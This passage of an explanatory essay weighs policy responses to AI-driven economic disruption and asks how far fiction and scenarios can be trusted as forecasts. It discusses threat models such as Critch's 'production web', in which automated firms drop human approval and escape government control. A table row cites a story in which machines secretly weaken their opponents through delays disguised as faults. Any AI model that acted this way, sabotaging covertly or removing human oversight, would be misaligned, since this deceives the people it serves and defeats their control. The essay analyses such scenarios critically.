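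International agreements could stop countries from undercutting one another. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that the leading AI countries could harmonise their taxes on digital services, so that companies neither avoid tax nor pay it twice. One precedent is the 15 per cent minimum tax on large multinationals, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021. If a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, its home country can collect another $10 million. The low-tax country then loses revenue without attracting companies. But such agreements are hard to maintain, and in January 2026 negotiators exempted American multinationals from the main rules of this one.

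Other proposals need fewer participants. The deal that Carl Shulman suggested to Critch would mainly involve China and an American-led group, and the plan by Arbel and colleagues to shut unregistered agents out of American markets needs no treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence, in which each great power threatens to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. That threat might stop a single large project, but it is poorly suited to a loss of control spread across thousands of ordinary companies.

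### The case against acting early

Critics argue that early restrictions would sacrifice real growth to prevent a speculative harm. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, says in *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* that both sides of the debate rely on oversimplified and overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. Small losses of growth also add up. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year instead of 4 is about 18 per cent smaller after 20 years, which leaves less money for medicine and pensions as well as luxuries.

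Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing computing now, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, a company that would have to pay such a tax. But their argument rests on a general result from 1971, that a tax on the tools of production pushes firms towards worse methods, while a tax on the finished product can raise money without doing so. They would accept a tax on computing if governments couldn't tax consumption well enough.

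Restrictions can also protect the largest firms. If compliance costs $200,000 a year, that is a fifth of revenue for a firm earning $1 million and 0.002 per cent for one earning $10 billion. The EU has responded by widening its exemptions for smaller companies. This objection should trouble supporters of regulation more than the one about growth, because they also fear concentration. Carvalho regards competition policy as a critical remedy, and Drago and Laine, in a summary of *The Intelligence Curse*, want safety technology that doesn't require central control and AI that helps people work instead of replacing them.

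The objection applies to some measures more than others. Registration and oversight involve paperwork, which is hardest on small firms, while a spending limit costs almost nothing and a public fund can buy shares at the market price. Exempting small firms from the paperwork would help, but a production web could consist of thousands of companies small enough to be exempt. A government could also pass a tax on AI capital now and keep the rate at zero until labour's share of tax revenue fell below a set level. This would do little to slow growth in the meantime, but the companies that expected to pay the tax would have years to lobby for its repeal.

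## How far can stories and scenarios be trusted as forecasts?

The case for acting early depends on how likely the scenarios are, and a story is poor evidence of that. It can show that a mechanism is coherent. In "Autofac", the factories will stop only when someone else produces the same goods, and their own operation prevents that. A reader can check this reasoning without any data. The story also prompts designers of real systems to ask who can cancel an order when circumstances change. But it isn't evidence of how often engineers write such rules, or how often everyone who could undo them dies, because Dick included both to make his plot work.

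### Why details make a story convincing

Each added detail gives a prediction another way to be wrong. A flood caused by an earthquake is still a flood, so it can't be more likely than a flood from any cause. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge the more detailed event to be more likely, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked students to estimate the chance of events in the following year. One group's average estimate for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people was 2.2 per cent. Another group's average estimate for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood was 3.1 per cent.

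Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a congress in Istanbul that summer, one group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 per cent. Another put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47 per cent. The invasion is a believable cause of the break, and people seem to judge how likely the break would be after an invasion without allowing enough for the chance that no invasion happens.

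The article *Conjunction Fallacy* invites readers to count the details that their favourite futurists add. The Citrini scenario has many, including an unemployment rate of 10.2 per cent and a 38 per cent fall in share prices. These figures make the memo more vivid but less likely to match events exactly. It would be fairer to judge the memo by its broader claim that AI could cause a recession by replacing office workers.

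Imagining several futures can distort people's judgement too. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* describes an experiment in which the political scientist Philip Tetlock asked experts to work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada. Their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise and 158 per cent after it, and the experts became less accurate. Open-minded specialists in the subject did worst. In a talk published by Edge, Tetlock warns against asking whether a story is interesting, which is easier to answer, instead of whether the forecast is accurate.

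### Long chains and separate routes

A scenario like the production web needs several things to happen. Suppose AI has to become able to run whole companies, firms have to remove human approval, automated firms have to start trading mainly with one another, governments have to fail to stop them, and the firms have to stop serving people. If each step has a 70 per cent chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all five is:

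0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

Every step is likely, but the whole chain is not. A defender of the scenario could answer that there are other ways to reach the same result. With three separate routes of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.7⁵)³ ≈ 42%

This holds only if the routes are independent. If all three depend on governments failing, for example, one effective government response could block them all. The table shows how much independence matters.

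| Steps that all three routes share | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Three of five | 30% |
| Four of five | 23% |
| All five | 17% |

An argument that an outcome is likely because many routes lead to it needs evidence that one route could succeed where another failed. Critch's versions of the production web provide little such evidence. They differ in which jobs software replaces first and in how banks respond, but in all of them companies can run without people and governments don't stop them in time.

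Steps within a single route can also depend on one another, which may make the scenario more likely. If one firm's decision to remove human approval pushes its rivals to do the same, the later steps become easier. If the first step has a 70 per cent chance, and each of the other four has a 90 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is 46 per cent. Critch argues largely that competition links the steps in this way. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss the scenario by multiplying five probabilities as if they were independent, although nobody has measured any of these probabilities.

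Agreement among authors isn't independent evidence either. In Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, Stross compares his genre to a language model trained on the output of earlier language models, because writers recycle one another's material. Critch noticed how much one of his stories resembled "Autofac". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) warns of a similar problem among professional forecasters, who share social networks and incentives with AI companies, so both groups may make the same errors.

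### Drama, money and political choices

Stross describes science fiction writers as entertainers who have to earn a living, and says any foresight is coincidental. A novel in which a licensing office notices a fault and the factory corrects it would be hard to sell, even if most such problems end that way. Readers of fiction therefore see far more disasters than successful repairs.

Companies can also profit from alarming predictions. The novelist Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that AI companies attract investment by promising that employers will replace workers with AI, keep half of the workers' salaries and pay the other half to the AI company. A warning about mass unemployment can therefore also serve as an advertisement. The warning may still be true, but payroll records are better evidence than a company's predictions about its own product.

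Davis (2021) argues in *Whose Singularity?* that hopeful corporate forecasts and dystopian fiction both tend towards technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by itself and drives social change. This belief hides who decides what to build and who benefits. The same criticism applies to any claim that competition forces firms to remove people, unless the claim also explains which laws on ownership, tax and liability make removing them profitable.

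Pueyo (2018), *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, states such conditions openly. It assumes AI that serves market goals perfectly and an economy with very few legal limits. A firm grows by reinvesting what remains after paying wages, taxes and its owners and replacing worn-out equipment. Firms that pay people less therefore grow faster, and firms without owners have an advantage over those that pay dividends.

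Suppose two firms each earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. One pays four percentage points to shareholders, while the other has no owners and reinvests everything. After 20 years the first is about 3.2 times its original size and the second about 6.7 times. Ownerless firms would therefore threaten shareholders as well as workers. But a government could remove the ownerless firm's advantage with a 40 per cent tax on its profits, or ban such firms. Pueyo concludes that superintelligent AI is a political problem as well as a technical one, and favours a smaller economy with more redistribution. Readers can reject that remedy and still accept that the outcome depends on policy, and that a scenario which leaves policy out makes the outcome look inevitable.

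### Corporations as slow AI

Stross also argues that people have lived with something like runaway AI for centuries. In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, he calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang shares this view, according to Boing Boing (2017).

A company has goals of its own, and it can replace any employee, including the chief executive. Its purpose may be to make cars or sell insurance, but it must also bring in money to avoid bankruptcy or a takeover by a larger company. Stross compares companies to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that can improve itself but cannot change its goal, so it turns all the metal it can reach into paperclips. He treats carmakers, oil companies and road builders as one such system, with about 1.25 million road deaths a year as a side effect.

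Stross describes two ways that government regulators fail to keep companies in check. Regulators need people who understand the industry, so they hire from it, and the new staff may favour their old colleagues. Rules can also arrive too late. When European websites had to start warning visitors about cookies in 2011, many sites were already tracking people by other means. Stross expects regulators to do even worse against real AI, which can change faster than the law.

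The comparison shows that an institution can pursue an aim that none of its staff would choose, even without a computer. But a company's staff can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, which is harder to expect of software. In his own example, Stross also credits government rules with making cars much safer than they were in the 1950s, when seat belts weren't standard. That took decades, and the comparison can't show whether regulators would have that long with companies run by AI.

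Stross is a better critic of institutions than a forecaster, and he would probably agree. In the same talk, he saw little evidence that self-directed, human-like AI would arrive soon. Less than nine years later, an AI agent was interviewing and selecting shop staff in San Francisco. *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (2023) quotes another talk in which he calls science fiction authors "terrible guides to the future". The title refers to a joke about a company that proudly builds a terrible invention from a novel written as a warning against it. Stross thinks several technology billionaires have made this mistake. He also objects to optimistic readings of *Accelerando*, pointing out in an online comment, posted as cstross, that humanity is extinct by the end of the book.

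A prediction can also help bring about what it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips. Chip companies then used it as a timetable because they expected to fall behind if they missed it. Similarly, if a board reads that all its rivals will soon remove human approval, it has a reason to do so first.

### What scenarios are good for

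Scenario planning is meant to test decisions, which doesn't require an exact probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. (Language models drafted most of their report, and researchers then checked and revised it.) A government could similarly compare a wage tax and a sales tax as ways to pay for pensions. If people keep their jobs, either could work. If AI takes over much of their work, the wage tax brings in less, while sales tax revenue holds up as long as people can still afford to buy things. That is a reason to consider the sales tax even if nobody knows which future will come. But no government can afford to prepare for every danger people can imagine, so planners still need rough estimates of probability.

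Sarma and colleagues also advise planners to decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. One trigger they suggest is AI automating more than half of AI research. The closest published figure is Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research and development Claude leads, which had reached about half that level by August 2026.

Conventional forecasts are not a reliable substitute for scenarios. In surveys of AI researchers taken only a year apart, the median forecast for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues rate forecasts of AI's economic impact among the least reliable evidence they reviewed.

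Fiction can also draw attention to a possibility early. Stross's self-directing companies appeared in *Accelerando* in 2005, nine years before Bayern described the zero-member LLC. Stross says the direction of events was already obvious when he wrote the book's opening story in 1998. For a story set ten years ahead, he used to assume that 90 per cent of that world already existed, 9 per cent would follow from known trends and 1 per cent would be a surprise. By 2017 he had changed these figures to 80, 15 and 5 per cent.

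A writer can seem to predict the future by looking closely at the present, as Vonnegut did at General Electric. In Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, Doctorow says he writes parables about existing technology and asks whom it serves and whom it is used against, rather than making predictions.

Fiction's record of prediction looks better than it is because readers remember the stories that came true. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists a 1959 story in which machines write novels, but it also lists a 1930 story in which people live entirely encased in silver wires, which has not happened.

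### Checking the claims

A scenario is easier to check if it includes dates and figures. *AI 2027*, which Scott Alexander and four others published in April 2025, has many of both. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, while most of the scenario's descriptive claims were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on one coding test by mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the predicted 85 per cent.

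The group graded its own work, but forecasters at FutureSearch, who had expected slower progress, also now find many of the predictions "scarily close" to reality. The lead author pushed back his estimate for the full automation of coding over 2025, then brought it forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Even one-year predictions often fail. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, counts 33 of its 69 past forecasts as correct and 13 as partly correct.

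Novels and most policy scenarios are harder to grade because they rarely give dates. An independent *AI 2027 Tracker* has a separate category for claims that nobody can test yet, and so does the table below. "Not observed" means the available evidence shows no sign of the claimed change.

| Claim | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software can recruit people for physical work (*Daemon*) | Borne out | Luna found painters online and instructed them by phone |
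| Software can do a manager's job before robots replace the staff (*Manna*) | Partly borne out | Luna directs shop staff, but people reviewed its decision to dismiss one |
| Companies can legally run with no person in charge (*Accelerando*) | Partly borne out | Delaware accepted a charter that put an LLC in place of the board, but a court might not |
| Firms remove human approval to keep up with rivals (Critch) | Partly borne out | Many firms have removed some approvals, but surveys can't show how much competition caused this |
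| Automated firms trade mainly with one another (Alexander, Critch) | Not observed | The shops and café run by AI agents sell to people |
| Governments come to rely on AI companies for revenue instead of workers (Drago and Laine) | Not observed | Income tax revenue rose in 28 of 36 OECD countries in 2024 |
| Benevolent machines secretly weaken their opponents ("The Evitable Conflict") | Untestable so far | A deliberate delay would look like an ordinary fault |
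| American unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent by June 2028 (Citrini) | Untestable so far | The date is 18 months away |

A different choice of claims would give a different score. Most of the successes also concern early steps, which people who expect a good outcome predict too. Christiano, for example, thought that firms serving their shareholders would automate just as quickly as the firms in Critch's scenario. In the five-step example, if the first two steps had already happened, the chance of the whole chain would rise from 17 to 34 per cent, which would be a good reason to look harder for evidence about the other three steps.
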